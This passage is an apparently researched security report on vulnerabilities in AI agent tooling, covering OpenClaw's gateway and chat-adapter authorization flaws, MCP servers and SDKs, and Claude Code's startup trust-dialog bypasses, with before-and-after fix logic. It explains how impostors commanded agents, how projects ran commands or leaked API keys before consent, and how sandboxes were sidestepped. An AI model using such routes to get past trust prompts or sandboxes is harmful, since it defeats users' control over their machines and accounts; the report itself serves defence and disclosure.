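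Kataoka (2024) reported in *REGRESSION (iOS 18)* that Safari 18 had broken a login service that loaded an image from a local program. WebKit allowed such content again in March 2025 but did not adopt the general exception. Almost a year later, Luz found that Safari still blocked unencrypted local WebSockets.

Alexey Proskuryakov, one of the WebKit contributors in the earlier discussion, wanted to block web pages from reaching local programs entirely. He doubted that a prompt could work, because users would have to decide whether to allow a connection without knowing its purpose or consequences. Chrome's prompt only partly addresses this objection, because users can't tell from its wording that the "app" is an agent with access to their mail.

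Still, a prompt is much better than a silent connection, especially for people who haven't updated OpenClaw. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026), a master's thesis at Radboud University, finds that the prompts also effectively mitigate traditional DNS rebinding attacks, but offer less protection when an attacker controls more than the website. Once someone clicks "Allow", the prompt doesn't limit what the page does with the connection. If their gateway is unpatched and has a weak password, the page can guess passwords as fast as it could in February.

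## OpenClaw's mistakes about who was connecting

In the ClawJacked attack, a web page got past the origin check by claiming to be the command-line tool. In the first half of 2026, OpenClaw also accepted callers' other claims about themselves, including their names and what permissions they should have. Some of these mistakes were in the gateway, and others in the code that connects it to chat apps.

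### A token that nobody had checked

The gateway normally expects a new client to present a device identity, which then needs pairing. A client that proved it knew the shared token or password could skip this step. In CVE-2026-28472, the gateway allowed the skip too early. According to GCVE's *GHSA-RV39-79C4-7459* (2026), a copy of the developers' advisory, the code tested whether the client had sent a token, when it should have tested whether the token was right:

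```
Before: if the client sent a token, skip the device check
After:  if the client sent a correct token or password, skip the device check
```

With an ordinary login this probably did little harm, because the gateway would still have refused a wrong token later. It was more serious with Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network and can identify whoever is connecting. A gateway that accepted this identification could let a client in without validating its token. The client could therefore send any text as a token and skip the device check. Depending on the version and settings, it might gain operator access.

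The fix came in version 2026.2.2. A client that relies on Tailscale alone must now present a device identity.

AISLE's *CVE-2026-28472*, a page from the security company that found the flaw, gives it a CVSS version 4 score of 9.2. The developers' advisory rates the attack's complexity as low, while the VulnCheck rating in NVD's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) puts it at high. VulnCheck's rating seems more realistic, since the attacker needed a gateway set up in a particular way and a route to it. The advisory adds that if only trusted users can reach the gateway, there is typically nobody to exploit the flaw. That reasoning would apply to someone whose private network has only their own devices on it, but not to a company where a stolen laptop is on the same network as the gateway.

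### Permissions the client chose for itself

The gateway should treat the scopes a client names in the handshake as a request and check them against its record for that client. In CVE-2026-22172, it had no record for background programs that logged in with the shared token or password and presented no device identity. GCVE's *GHSA-RQPP-RJJ8-7WV8* (2026) explains that the gateway let these programs keep whatever scopes they declared, including the administrator scope.

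```
Before: grant the scopes that the client asked for
After:  grant them only if a device identity or the trusted dashboard backs them
```

The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.12 and added tests for clients without a device identity.

OSV's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) rates the flaw at 9.4, which looks high because an attacker first needed the shared secret, and OpenClaw's documentation treats anyone who has it as a trusted operator. The flaw probably most affected people who had given the secret to an automated script and expected the script's narrow scopes to limit what it could do.

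The rating looks even stranger beside OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), an advisory from ten days earlier for a flaw that scored 5.3. A client could log in with the shared secret, attach an unpaired device identity and assign itself operator scopes, again including administrator. Both attacks need the same secret and give the attacker much the same access, so it is hard to see what justifies a gap of four points.

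### Pairing that granted too much

OpenClaw has a separate scope for pairing, so that a client can manage devices without full administrator rights. CVE-2026-32922 let a client with only the pairing scope get around that limit. The flaw was in the function that replaces a paired device's token, which lets the caller choose the device and the new token's scopes. According to a copy of the advisory published by Corgea, which makes code-scanning software, the gateway checked whether the device was allowed to have those scopes but not whether the caller was.

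```
Before: the new token's scopes must be ones the device may have
After:  they must be ones the device may have and the caller already has
```

The old rule was unsafe because the caller could obtain the new token, which one might expect to go to the device. Someone with only the pairing scope could therefore pick a device that had administrator approval, ask for a replacement token and become an administrator.

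NVD's *CVE-2026-32922* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 and lists remote code execution on connected nodes as a possible result. To run code there, an attacker would first use the new token to change a node's rules for approving commands. On a gateway without nodes, the attacker would still get administrator access. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.11.

The corrected rule follows the principle that nobody should be able to grant more authority than they have. OpenClaw's developers seem to have applied this principle one function at a time. The function for approving new devices had the same omission, which Averlon's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq* lists as fixed in version 2026.3.22. Three versions later, according to Averlon's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8*, the developers stopped the gateway from silently upgrading a paired device from read-only to administrator access when the device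 reconnected locally with the shared secret. In April, GitLab's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026) recorded another flaw in the token-replacement function, which could issue tokens for roles that nobody had approved for the device. One central check on every grant of authority might have caught all of these flaws.

### A device token that outlived the shared one

In CVE-2026-53817, the gateway considered whether a request seemed to come from nearby when pairing with the dashboard. According to Corgea's copy of the advisory, a caller could forge this information on some gateways, such as those open to the local network, and receive a lasting device token with administrator rights.

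The faulty rule was roughly to trust a request enough to pair if it looked local. The advisory doesn't describe the new check in detail, but it has to treat a request as local only on evidence the caller can't forge. This flaw differs from the silent pairing that ClawJacked exploited, where the connection really did come from the user's machine.

The attack required network access and some way to log in, such as the shared token, so it did not work for a stranger on the internet. But a contractor who had the shared token for one afternoon could have used it to get a permanent credential. Changing the shared token, as depthfirst had told users to do after the January leak, would not have cancelled that credential. The owner would also have had to find the unfamiliar device in the list and remove it.

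Separate device tokens are otherwise a sensible design, since they let an owner change the shared secret without pairing every phone again. But after a break-in, the owner has to revoke the device tokens as well as change the secret. Revocation also had a bug, CVE-2026-53843, which according to Corgea let a device with a surviving session restore a node token's authority after the owner had revoked it.

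The developers fixed the forged-location flaw in version 2026.5.22. VulnCheck's *Control UI Locality Spoofing in Device Pairing* scores it at 8.7, and Corgea lists it at 8.0.

### Senders who borrowed a name

Many people instruct OpenClaw through a chat app. For each chat service, OpenClaw has an adapter, a module that receives messages and checks whether the sender may command the agent. The owner usually lists the approved senders in an allowlist.

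Suwansathit and colleagues examined 35 advisories about these adapters from February 2026, covering 15 platforms. Thirteen involved allowlists that matched a name the sender could change. Ten involved messages whose origin the adapter had not verified. The other twelve involved leaked secrets, such as Telegram bot tokens written to a log, or outside text that reached the agent unfiltered.

The clearest example involves Nextcloud Talk, the chat service of a platform that organizations host themselves. Each Nextcloud user has a permanent ID and a display name, which they can change at any time. Suppose the owner's allowlist contains "alice", meaning the user whose ID is alice. OpenClaw's adapter checked the sender's ID against the list and, if that didn't match, checked their display name. Another user on the same server could therefore change their display name to "alice" and give the agent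 orders.

```
Before: accept the sender if their ID or display name is on the list
After:  accept the sender if their ID is on the list
```

The attacker needed no special rights on the server and didn't have to steal anything from the real Alice. OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) rates the flaw at 9.3, though it affected only people who had installed the Nextcloud Talk plugin, which doesn't come with OpenClaw. Version 2026.2.6 of the plugin fixes the flaw.

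Telegram's version of the problem was slower to exploit. A Telegram account has a permanent number and, optionally, a username. Only one account can have a given username at a time, so a stranger can't copy it, but someone else can claim it if its holder gives it up. An owner who had approved @alice would unknowingly have approved whoever took that name next. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 6.9. The gap between the two scores makes sense, since the Telegram attacker has to wait for a name to become available.

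The developers had tested this behavior and thought it was correct. One automated test confirmed that the adapter let group messages through when the sender's username was on the list. When the developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.14, they kept the scenario, renamed the test to say that such messages are blocked, and changed the expected number of delivered messages from one to zero. Nextcloud Talk's name matching also had passing tests. The tests didn't reveal these flaws because they checked that the code did what the developers intended, and the intended behavior was insecure.

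After the Telegram fix, allowlists that contained usernames stopped working, so the developers extended OpenClaw's repair command to look up each username's numeric Telegram ID and save it in the settings. The lookup presumably returns the ID of whoever has the username now. If @alice had already passed to someone else, the repair would make that person's access permanent. Owners with old lists would be safer asking their contacts for their IDs.

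### Messages that nobody had verified

Chat and phone services often deliver messages by webhook, an automatic request to an address on the user's server. Anyone who learns that address can also send requests to it, so services sign theirs. The service computes a code from the message and a secret it shares with the receiver, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that the codes match.

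The ten webhook advisories describe OpenClaw adapters that accepted requests without this check. The adapter for Telnyx, a phone service, didn't have the check, and the Telegram adapter skipped it when it shouldn't have. Often this happened because the code explicitly exempted requests from the same machine or through a proxy, a program that relays traffic.

```
Before: accept the message if its signature is valid or it arrived by a trusted local route
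After:  accept the message if its signature is valid
```

The exception for Twilio, another phone service, shows why this was dangerous. GitLab ties the exception to an option for users of the free tier of ngrok, which gives a program on a private machine a public address. A tunnel like this typically delivers internet traffic through a helper program on the user's own machine, so a request from anywhere can look local to the adapter. OpenClaw's documentation called the option "less secure". Suwansathit and colleagues think "incorrect" would have been the right word, and they have a point, because turning the option on left no verification.

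An adapter needs to check both the sender's permanent ID against an allowlist and the webhook's signature. The allowlist alone doesn't stop a forged webhook, because IDs aren't secret and someone who writes the whole message can put the owner's ID in it. Even a perfect signature check would have let through the false Alice's message to the agent, because Nextcloud really did send it.

### Why so many adapters had the same flaw

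Suwansathit and colleagues blame the mistakes on different developers writing the adapters separately, each from one platform's documentation, with no shared code in OpenClaw for identifying senders. Every affected platform documented which of its identifiers were permanent, but the developers used names instead.

Convenience probably explains much of this. An owner knows a colleague's name but has to look up a nine-digit account number, so a developer who wants easy setup will accept the name.

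The paper argues that one shared function, written and audited once, would have prevented all thirteen allowlist flaws. It might have, but if that function had accepted names, every adapter would have had the same flaw, though a single fix would have corrected them all.

Most of the fixes removed code. The adapters already compared the permanent ID in each message, so the developers could delete the name comparison, which only gave senders a second way to pass the check. The Twilio fix deleted the exception. For Nextcloud Talk, the developers also removed "name" from the check's possible results, so any other code that still relied on a name match would cause a build error. No fix needed new cryptography, which suggests that the developers could have written the safe version in the first place.

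The first fix for Discord was weaker, perhaps because removing a feature annoys the people who use it. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026), from February 23, says that name-based entries "remain supported for compatibility" and only recommends IDs. The next day, OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in* turned off direct name matching unless the owner enables a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". According to OpenClaw's documentation, its security audit also warns about lists that rely on changeable names.

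### The same flaw again in May

The Telegram error survived in code that the February change apparently didn't reach. The security engineer Philip Garabandic used an AI-driven tool to search OpenClaw for repeats of its earlier vulnerabilities. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that he found the error in five more places. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* identifies them as the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams.

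VPN Central's account of the mechanism is interesting because the check on each message could be correct. The error came earlier, when OpenClaw started up and converted the names on the list into IDs:

```
At startup:      find who is called "alice" now, and store that person's ID
On each message: accept the sender if their ID is stored
```

An attacker who took the name before a restart would get their own permanent ID onto the list. From then on they would pass every ID check, even if they changed their name back. Someone reviewing only the message-handling code would have seen nothing wrong. The safe rule is to require IDs in the settings from the start.

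OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) lists the Slack flaw as fixed in version 2026.5.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) lists the Discord flaw as fixed in 2026.5.7. Both flaws have a severity score of 8.6. An attacker needed an account on the service, and the attack worked only if the owner had listed people by name, so users who had followed the February advice and switched to IDs should have been safe.

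A permanent ID can still be the wrong one to check. OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026) describes a check on who may give commands that also accepted the conversation's ID. If an owner had put a group chat on the allowlist, presumably everyone in the group could have given commands. A client with ordinary write access to the gateway could also edit the allowlists through a chat command, even though changing the same settings directly required administrator rights. According to GitLab's advisory, the developers had already added the missing check to two similar commands, but this one "was left behind".

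AISLE, which reported many of these flaws, describes OpenClaw's allowlists, approval gates and identity checks as different implementations of the same question, "is this caller authorized?" This description also fits the gateway flaws. OpenClaw checked authorization in dozens of places, and each check could be wrong independently of the others.

### What the sandbox does for an impostor

Suppose the false Alice asks an agent to run a script, and the agent's owner has turned on the container sandbox. The container limits what the script can do, just as it would if the model had picked up a malicious script by accident. But the agent still follows her instructions, because the adapter has already accepted her as someone the agent works for. If she asks the agent to search the owner's mail and send her a summary, and the mail tool runs outside the container, the sandbox has no effect.

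Sandboxing more of the system would help somewhat. Guillaume Ross, an IANS expert adviser, recommends running tools like OpenClaw in containers, virtual machines or remote systems that have only the access they need. An impostor can then reach only what the agent can reach. But most people install an assistant to give it access to their mail and files, which an impostor could then reach too.

According to Corgea, in versions before 2026.5.4, any sender who could give the agent ordinary commands could also issue a pairing code if the owner had enabled the device-pairing plugin. The sender could use that code to enroll their own device as an operator or a node, and it would keep its credentials until the owner removed the device. The Slack name flaw lasted until version 2026.5.3. On an earlier version with both features in use, a stranger using a colleague's name could plausibly have started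 with a Slack message and gained a lasting connection to the gateway. With enough scopes on that connection, they could have turned the sandbox off.

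## MCP tools that trusted whoever connected

Like OpenClaw, several popular tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2025 trusted any connection from the user's own machine. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month. A mistake in one of those kits can therefore spread to many products.

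An MCP server offers tools, such as searching a database or controlling a browser. An MCP client, which is part of the agent's application, connects to the server and makes the tool calls that the model generates. A stranger might reach a tool server on the user's machine and call its tools, so the server has to check who is calling. The client might also connect to a server that an attacker runs, so the client has to be careful with what the server sends back.

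### How a client connects and signs in

MCP has two standard ways to connect. With stdio, the application starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. A web page can't reach this server directly because the server doesn't listen on the network. With Streamable HTTP, the server listens at a web address, either on the user's machine or elsewhere. It receives messages as web requests, so it needs to check who sent each one.

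For this, MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, divide the process into phases, which run roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to an authorization server, the service that signs users in and issues tokens.
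2. The client looks up that service's details, including the address of its sign-in page. It also establishes an identity for itself, with a callback address where it wants to receive the result.
3. The client opens the sign-in page in the user's browser, and the user signs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends the browser to the callback address with a temporary code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to its later requests.

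A protection called PKCE lets the server check that the client exchanging the code is the one that opened the sign-in page. The client generates a secret and sends only a value derived from it when it opens that page. It must reveal the secret itself to exchange the code, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.

Many MCP servers then repeat much of this process with another company. For example, a server for the note-taking service Notion needs its own token from Notion to work on the user's notes. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers in depth, and 81 had a second sign-in of this kind.

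### A debugging tool that ran commands for anyone

Developers use MCP Inspector to test and debug MCP servers. It has a client, which the developer works in, and a local proxy, which talks to the server under test. If that server uses stdio, the proxy starts it by running a command on the developer's machine.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the client and the proxy, so anyone who could send the proxy a request could make it launch a command. Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable found the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.4. Tenable reported that developers were downloading the tool more than 38,000 times a week.

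The proxy was designed to start programs, so an attacker only had to send it a request. As with OpenClaw, listening only on the loopback address would not have kept out web pages in the developer's browser. The same-origin policy still lets a page send many simple requests to other origins, and a request that starts a program can do damage even if the page can't read the reply.

Such an attack could work without a model or agent. The proxy ran the command with the developer's permissions, so a sandbox around an agent's tool calls would not have confined the command.

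### A protection that the official kits left off

Many developers build MCP servers with a software development kit, a library that handles the protocol's details. The official Python and TypeScript kits included protection against DNS rebinding, the attack in which an attacker re-points a hostile site's domain name to the user's machine. Both kits left this protection off by default.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) covers the Python kit, and its *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) covers the TypeScript kit. A server was vulnerable if it used HTTP, ran on the user's own machine, required no login, and had the protection off. A hostile website could then call the server's tools as if it were the user's agent. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) lists a score of 7.6 for the TypeScript flaw.

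The advisories describe these circumstances as limited, but they don't seem unusual. A developer who writes a small tool for their own machine has little obvious reason to add a login, and a loopback address looks private. MITRE's *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol Python SDK* (2025) classifies the problem as an insecure default. That seems right, since the SDK included the protection but left it off, and most developers probably never thought about it.

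Microsoft's Playwright MCP server, which lets an agent operate a web browser, had a similar gap. According to GCVE (2026), it didn't validate the Origin header, so a website could use DNS rebinding to call the server's tools. Jonathan Leitschuh is credited with discovering the flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) scores at 7.2. If the browser that the server controlled was logged in to the user's accounts, an attacker could plausibly have used those accounts.

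The patches for these four products changed the following:

| Software | Before the patch | Patched version | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector | No authentication between client and proxy | 0.14.1 | The proxy requires authentication |
| Python kit | DNS rebinding protection off by default | 1.23.0 | On by default for local servers built with FastMCP, the kit's higher-level interface |
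| TypeScript kit | DNS rebinding protection off by default | 1.24.0 | On by default for local servers created with the kit's helper function |
| Playwright server | No check of the Origin header | 0.0.40 | The server checks the header |

The kits' new defaults don't cover servers assembled from lower-level parts, so developers of those servers still have to add the protection themselves. A patched kit helps a server's users only after the developer adopts it and the users update their copies of the server.

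The kit patches also don't add a login, so other programs on the same machine can still call the tools. OpenClaw's developers made much the same compromise after ClawJacked.

A sandbox can help against these flaws if it contains the tool server itself. An attacker who calls a file tool inside a container can reach only the files the container exposes. But many users sandbox only the commands their agent runs, and a website that connects directly to the tool server bypasses the agent. A sandboxed database tool also still gives its caller access to the database.

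### A sign-in address that could run a command

The flaw in mcp-remote worked in the opposite direction, letting a hostile server attack the user's client. mcp-remote is a program that lets an application built for local stdio servers use a remote server. It connects to the remote server and handles the sign-in.

During sign-in, mcp-remote gets the address of the sign-in page from the server and opens it in the user's browser. Before the fix, it passed the address to the operating system without checking that it was safe. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) explains that a malicious server could supply a crafted address that made the user's machine run a command.

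Or Peles of JFrog, a software security company, discovered the flaw, CVE-2025-6514. It has a severity score of 9.6 and affects versions 0.0.5 through 0.1.15. JFrog links to the fix but offers no workaround. A client should accept only ordinary web addresses for a sign-in page and should open them in a way that prevents the operating system from running them as commands.

The attack required the user to connect to an untrusted server, so it did not threaten people who used only a few well-run services. But public directories list thousands of MCP servers, and people try them out the way they try apps. Even a user who was careful about which tools to allow might reasonably have thought it harmless to connect to a server and look at its sign-in page.

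In JFrog's account, the command ran while mcp-remote was still setting up the connection. The user hadn't signed in yet, and the client had no token. The model hadn't called any of the server's tools, so no approval prompt for tool calls would have appeared and no sandbox for them would have started. mcp-remote ran as an ordinary program with the user's rights.

A sandbox around mcp-remote itself would have limited the damage, though it would have had to let the program use the network and open the user's browser. Most people probably wouldn't think to isolate a program whose only job is to make a connection.

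OAuth didn't help because it mainly protects servers from unknown clients. A valid sign-in lets the server identify the user who approved the client, but it doesn't show the user whether the server is trustworthy.

### What the specification requires

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, didn't require authentication. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to MCP's origins as a tool for local use. Revisions in 2025 added OAuth, PKCE and checks on a token's intended recipient. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes revisions up to the one that took effect on July 28, 2026, which was still current in September.

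Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires ("MUST") servers to validate the Origin header on every incoming connection and to refuse a request whose header is present but invalid. It only recommends ("SHOULD") that local servers listen on the loopback address alone and that all servers authenticate their callers.

A request without an Origin header can still pass this check, which is sensible because programs other than browsers usually don't send one.

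OAuth is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from the previous revision, recommends it for HTTP servers that support authorization and advises against it for stdio servers. WorkOS reports that authorization remains optional in the July revision. Researchers sometimes describe the rules as stricter, as when Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, writes that the June 2025 revision mandated OAuth for all hosted servers with multiple customers. The detailed OAuth requirements apply only to servers that support authorization, so running a server open to everyone goes against a recommendation without breaking a requirement.

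Servers that do use OAuth must publish information that directs clients to the right authorization server. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also discourages dynamic client registration, in which an unknown client registers itself automatically. It keeps this method for older services but recommends that clients instead publish their details at a web address the authorization server can look up.

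The new revision also addresses confusion between authorization servers, since one client may deal with many. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client must now check which authorization server sent a sign-in response whenever the response includes that information. Credentials from one authorization server are tied to it, so the client shouldn't reuse them with another.

The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) are stricter about tokens than about whether a server requires a login. When a client requests a token, it must name the server it wants to use. That server must accept only tokens issued for it, and it may not pass a client's token to another service. Without these rules, a hostile server could take the token a user's client had sent it and present it to another server that trusts the same authorization server.

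This protection works only if the authorization server supports it. It also doesn't stop a thief from using a token at the server it was meant for, as in the January attack on OpenClaw. The rules on tokens don't help with the mcp-remote flaw, because the command ran before the client had a token.

### How many servers comply

Three studies published in 2026 measured how remote MCP servers handle logins, but none reports how many servers check the Origin header. Internet scans also can't reach servers that listen only on loopback, the ones the kits' old defaults put at risk. It is therefore still unclear how many local servers comply with the origin rule.

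Zhou and colleagues have the largest sample. They found 28,715 possible servers through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and sent each one an MCP greeting. 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false positive. Of the 7,973 servers:

- 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication.
- 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.
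- 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or key.

Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, and some tools may be open on purpose. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its owners had mistakenly left without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

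The researchers also tested OAuth in practice. They chose servers that supported dynamic client registration, then removed duplicates, broken servers and those that outsiders couldn't sign in to. All 119 that remained had at least one flaw. This doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed, because the 119 are a small and unusual part of the 2,428. They all supported dynamic client registration, which produced the most common flaw.

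On 114 servers, an anonymous client could register any callback address. An attacker could register their own address and send the victim a link to the genuine sign-in page. If the victim approved, the authorization server would send the authorization code to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token and take over the victim's MCP session. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the sign-in request and so knows the secret.

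A clear consent page might have warned the victim, but on 72 of the servers the page didn't show where the code would go. 81 servers also let clients leave out PKCE or use a weaker form of it. The paper reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts for each type add up to 335.

Not all of these flaws breach the specification. Zhou and colleagues ask that the specification require limits on callback addresses, which suggests that a server could accept any address and still comply. Their tests also predate the July revision.

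For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned for servers four times in July 2026, using eleven sources that included software registries and public records of website certificates. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them, of which 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This figure is much higher than Zhou and colleagues' results would suggest, mainly because he left out servers that required a login when he first probed them, so his sample leans heavily toward open servers.

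Padilla also calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated" at one point, which is too strong because some of those servers used fixed tokens or keys. In the one scan where he counted servers that exposed tools without requiring any credential, he found 106 out of 464, or about 23%.

Most worryingly, he found that the 640 servers advertised 687 tools for running shell commands with no login. He identified these largely from their names and descriptions, so some may be harmless or run inside a container. Still, a stranger who finds a working one can run commands on that server without tricking a model or stealing a password.

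Padilla blames defaults more than careless developers. MCP began with stdio, where the operating system keeps outsiders away from the server, and developers who later moved to HTTP had to add a login themselves. He recommends that MCP SDKs turn on OAuth by default for HTTP servers.

Sohail's results fit this explanation, though his sample is small. He tried 179 addresses from two public directories and reached 76 servers. Smithery, a commercial platform that puts its own login in front of its customers' servers, hosted 56 of them. Of those, 53 required authentication, none were open and 3 failed to connect properly. Among the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required authentication and 7 were open. Sohail acknowledges that more careful developers may prefer Smithery. He dates his measurements to June 2025, so they may be a year older than Padilla's.

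Platform logins make it harder for users to vet a server before signing in. A hostile server can hide instructions to the model in its tool descriptions, and automated scanners can look for these only if the server gives them access. Sohail found that 63 of the 76 servers didn't give scanners access, so a user may have to sign in before checking whether a server's tools are safe. With a vulnerable copy of mcp-remote, starting to sign in was enough to let the server run a command.

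## What Claude Code did before the user agreed to trust a project

Coding agents read a project's settings when they start, and in 2025 two popular ones acted on those settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Researchers have studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, most closely. It usually runs in a terminal on the developer's machine, where it can edit files and run commands.

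### From opening a folder to running a command

A developer usually gets a project by cloning its repository, which copies the project's files and history to their machine. A coding agent then starts in roughly this order:

1. The developer opens the folder and starts the agent in it.
2. The agent reads its settings, some of which may have come with the project.
3. It asks whether the developer trusts the folder.
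4. After a yes, it connects to the language model, using an API key, a secret that tells the model's provider whose account to charge.
5. The model proposes commands, and the agent runs them, perhaps in a sandbox.

The question in step 3 lets the developer reject a stranger's project before it can do harm. The sandbox limits the damage from commands in step 5. In Claude Code the sandbox is optional and, according to Anthropic's documentation, covers shell commands. If the agent acts on a project's settings in step 2, it does so before either protection applies.

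Claude Code lets a project include its own settings file so that everyone on a team gets the same configuration. Anyone who can get a change into the repository can edit that file. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) point out that developers tend to see such files as metadata and review them less carefully than code. Their employer, the security company Check Point, reported three flaws in Claude Code to Anthropic between July and October 2025.

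### A hook that ran after a vague question

The first flaw involved hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, for instance to tidy formatting after each edit. A project's settings file can define them. Donenfeld and Vanunu wrote a harmless hook to open the calculator at startup. When they started Claude Code and agreed to trust the folder, the calculator opened immediately.

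Users had expected Claude Code to ask again before executing files. According to the trust dialog, it might execute files "with your permission", and it did ask before running ordinary shell commands. Users had consented, but the dialog hadn't properly explained that accepting it let Claude Code execute files without asking again. Anthropic acknowledged in its advisory, which GitLab reproduces, that this "may not have been clear to a user". Anthropic made the warning clearer and published the advisory on August 29, 2025.

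### Tool servers that started before the answer (CVE-2025-59536)

After the warning was improved, Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way to run a command without the user's consent. A project can also list MCP servers for the agent to use, and Claude Code starts a local server by running a command from that list. It normally asked the user first, but two settings let a user approve a project's servers in advance. Claude Code accepted those settings from the project's own file, so a project could approve its own servers.

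This time the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog, before the researchers could have read it. An attacker could have replaced the calculator with any command, which would have run with the developer's full privileges.

MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) lists every version before 1.0.111 as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 8.7. Check Point reported the flaw on September 3, Anthropic fixed it on September 22, and the record appeared on October 3 with a note from CISA that the agency knew of no exploitation. Since the fix, a project's servers need the user's approval regardless of the project's settings.

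### An API key sent to the wrong server (CVE-2026-21852)

A project's settings can also define environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they run. One of these determines where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes using it to route requests through a company's own proxy, but a hostile project could set it to the attacker's server.

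Donenfeld and Vanunu recorded Claude Code's traffic and saw it send several requests before they had responded to the trust dialog. The requests included file names and recent commit messages, apparently to prepare the session, and every request carried the full API key. A developer who opened the folder and refused to trust it would already have had the key exposed. OpenClaw's dashboard had much the same flaw, because it sent its gateway token to an address taken from a link.

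The thief could run up charges on the victim's account and reach files that the victim's team had stored with Anthropic. Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers download a file they had uploaded, so they used the key to ask Claude for a copy and downloaded that. They could also delete files and add new ones.

NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists a severity score of only 5.3, which came from GitHub. The score should be lower than the one for CVE-2025-59536, because the attacker couldn't run commands on the developer's machine. But the 5.3 score includes no harm to any system beyond Claude Code, which is hard to reconcile with the risk to the team's files.

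Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65 by holding back all requests to the model until the user has answered. Check Point dates the fix to December 28, 2025, but it was probably earlier, because another researcher reports that Anthropic had patched other flaws in the later version 2.0.71 by December 16. The advisory followed on January 21, 2026.

Anthropic's deployment guide suggests a second defense that doesn't depend on the order of events. The key stays in a proxy outside the agent's environment, and the proxy adds it to each outgoing request. A redirected request would then have revealed file names but no key.

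### The editor extension's open connection (CVE-2025-52882)

An earlier flaw let a website reach Claude Code without the user opening a hostile project. Anthropic's extensions for connecting Claude Code to code editors such as VS Code ran a local MCP server, and the program in the terminal talked to it over WebSocket. As Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains, the server didn't authenticate connections, so a page in the developer's browser could connect too. The port number varied, but a script on the page could try different ports until a server replied.

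Datadog demonstrated the theft of a file, and its summary also mentions remote command execution. According to the official description in Debian's *CVE-2025-52882*, however, an attacker could read any file and see what the developer had open or selected, but could execute code only when the developer had a Jupyter notebook (a document that mixes text with runnable code) open and accepted something malicious.

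To fix this, the extension now stores a secret token in a file on the developer's disk, and the terminal program presents it when connecting to the server. A web page can't read the file, so it can't log in, but other programs running under the developer's account presumably can read it.

OSV's *Claude Code Improper Authorization via websocket connections from arbitrary origins* (2025), published on June 23, rates the flaw at 8.8. Versions 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 of the VS Code extension were vulnerable. Anthropic withdrew them from the extension stores and set the extension to update itself, but developers had to restart the extension or the editor for the patch to take effect.

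### More ways around the question

Anthropic repeatedly had to fix the startup sequence. Yaniv Nizry, a researcher at the code-checking company Sonar, logged what Claude Code did before the trust dialog and noticed that it ran Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Claude Code chose the Git command itself, and the command only checked the folder's status. But Git reads a configuration file inside the project folder, and that file can name a program for Git to run.

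Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* reports that version 2.0.34 stopped making that call before the user consented. In version 2.0.50, Nizry found five other Git commands that still ran too early, one of which could also start a program of the attacker's choice. Git doesn't copy this configuration file when someone clones a repository, so the attacker would have needed to deliver the folder another way, such as in an archive.

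Nizry also found that Claude Code could run some hooks before the dialog, as well as the script that a setting names for fetching the API key. These needed only the project's settings file, so an ordinary clone was enough.

Two later flaws let a project avoid the trust dialog. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) reports that Claude Code read its permission mode from the project before deciding whether to show the dialog, so a project could suppress it by choosing a permissive mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes how a project could pass itself off as a folder the user already trusted, if the attacker knew or guessed that folder's path.

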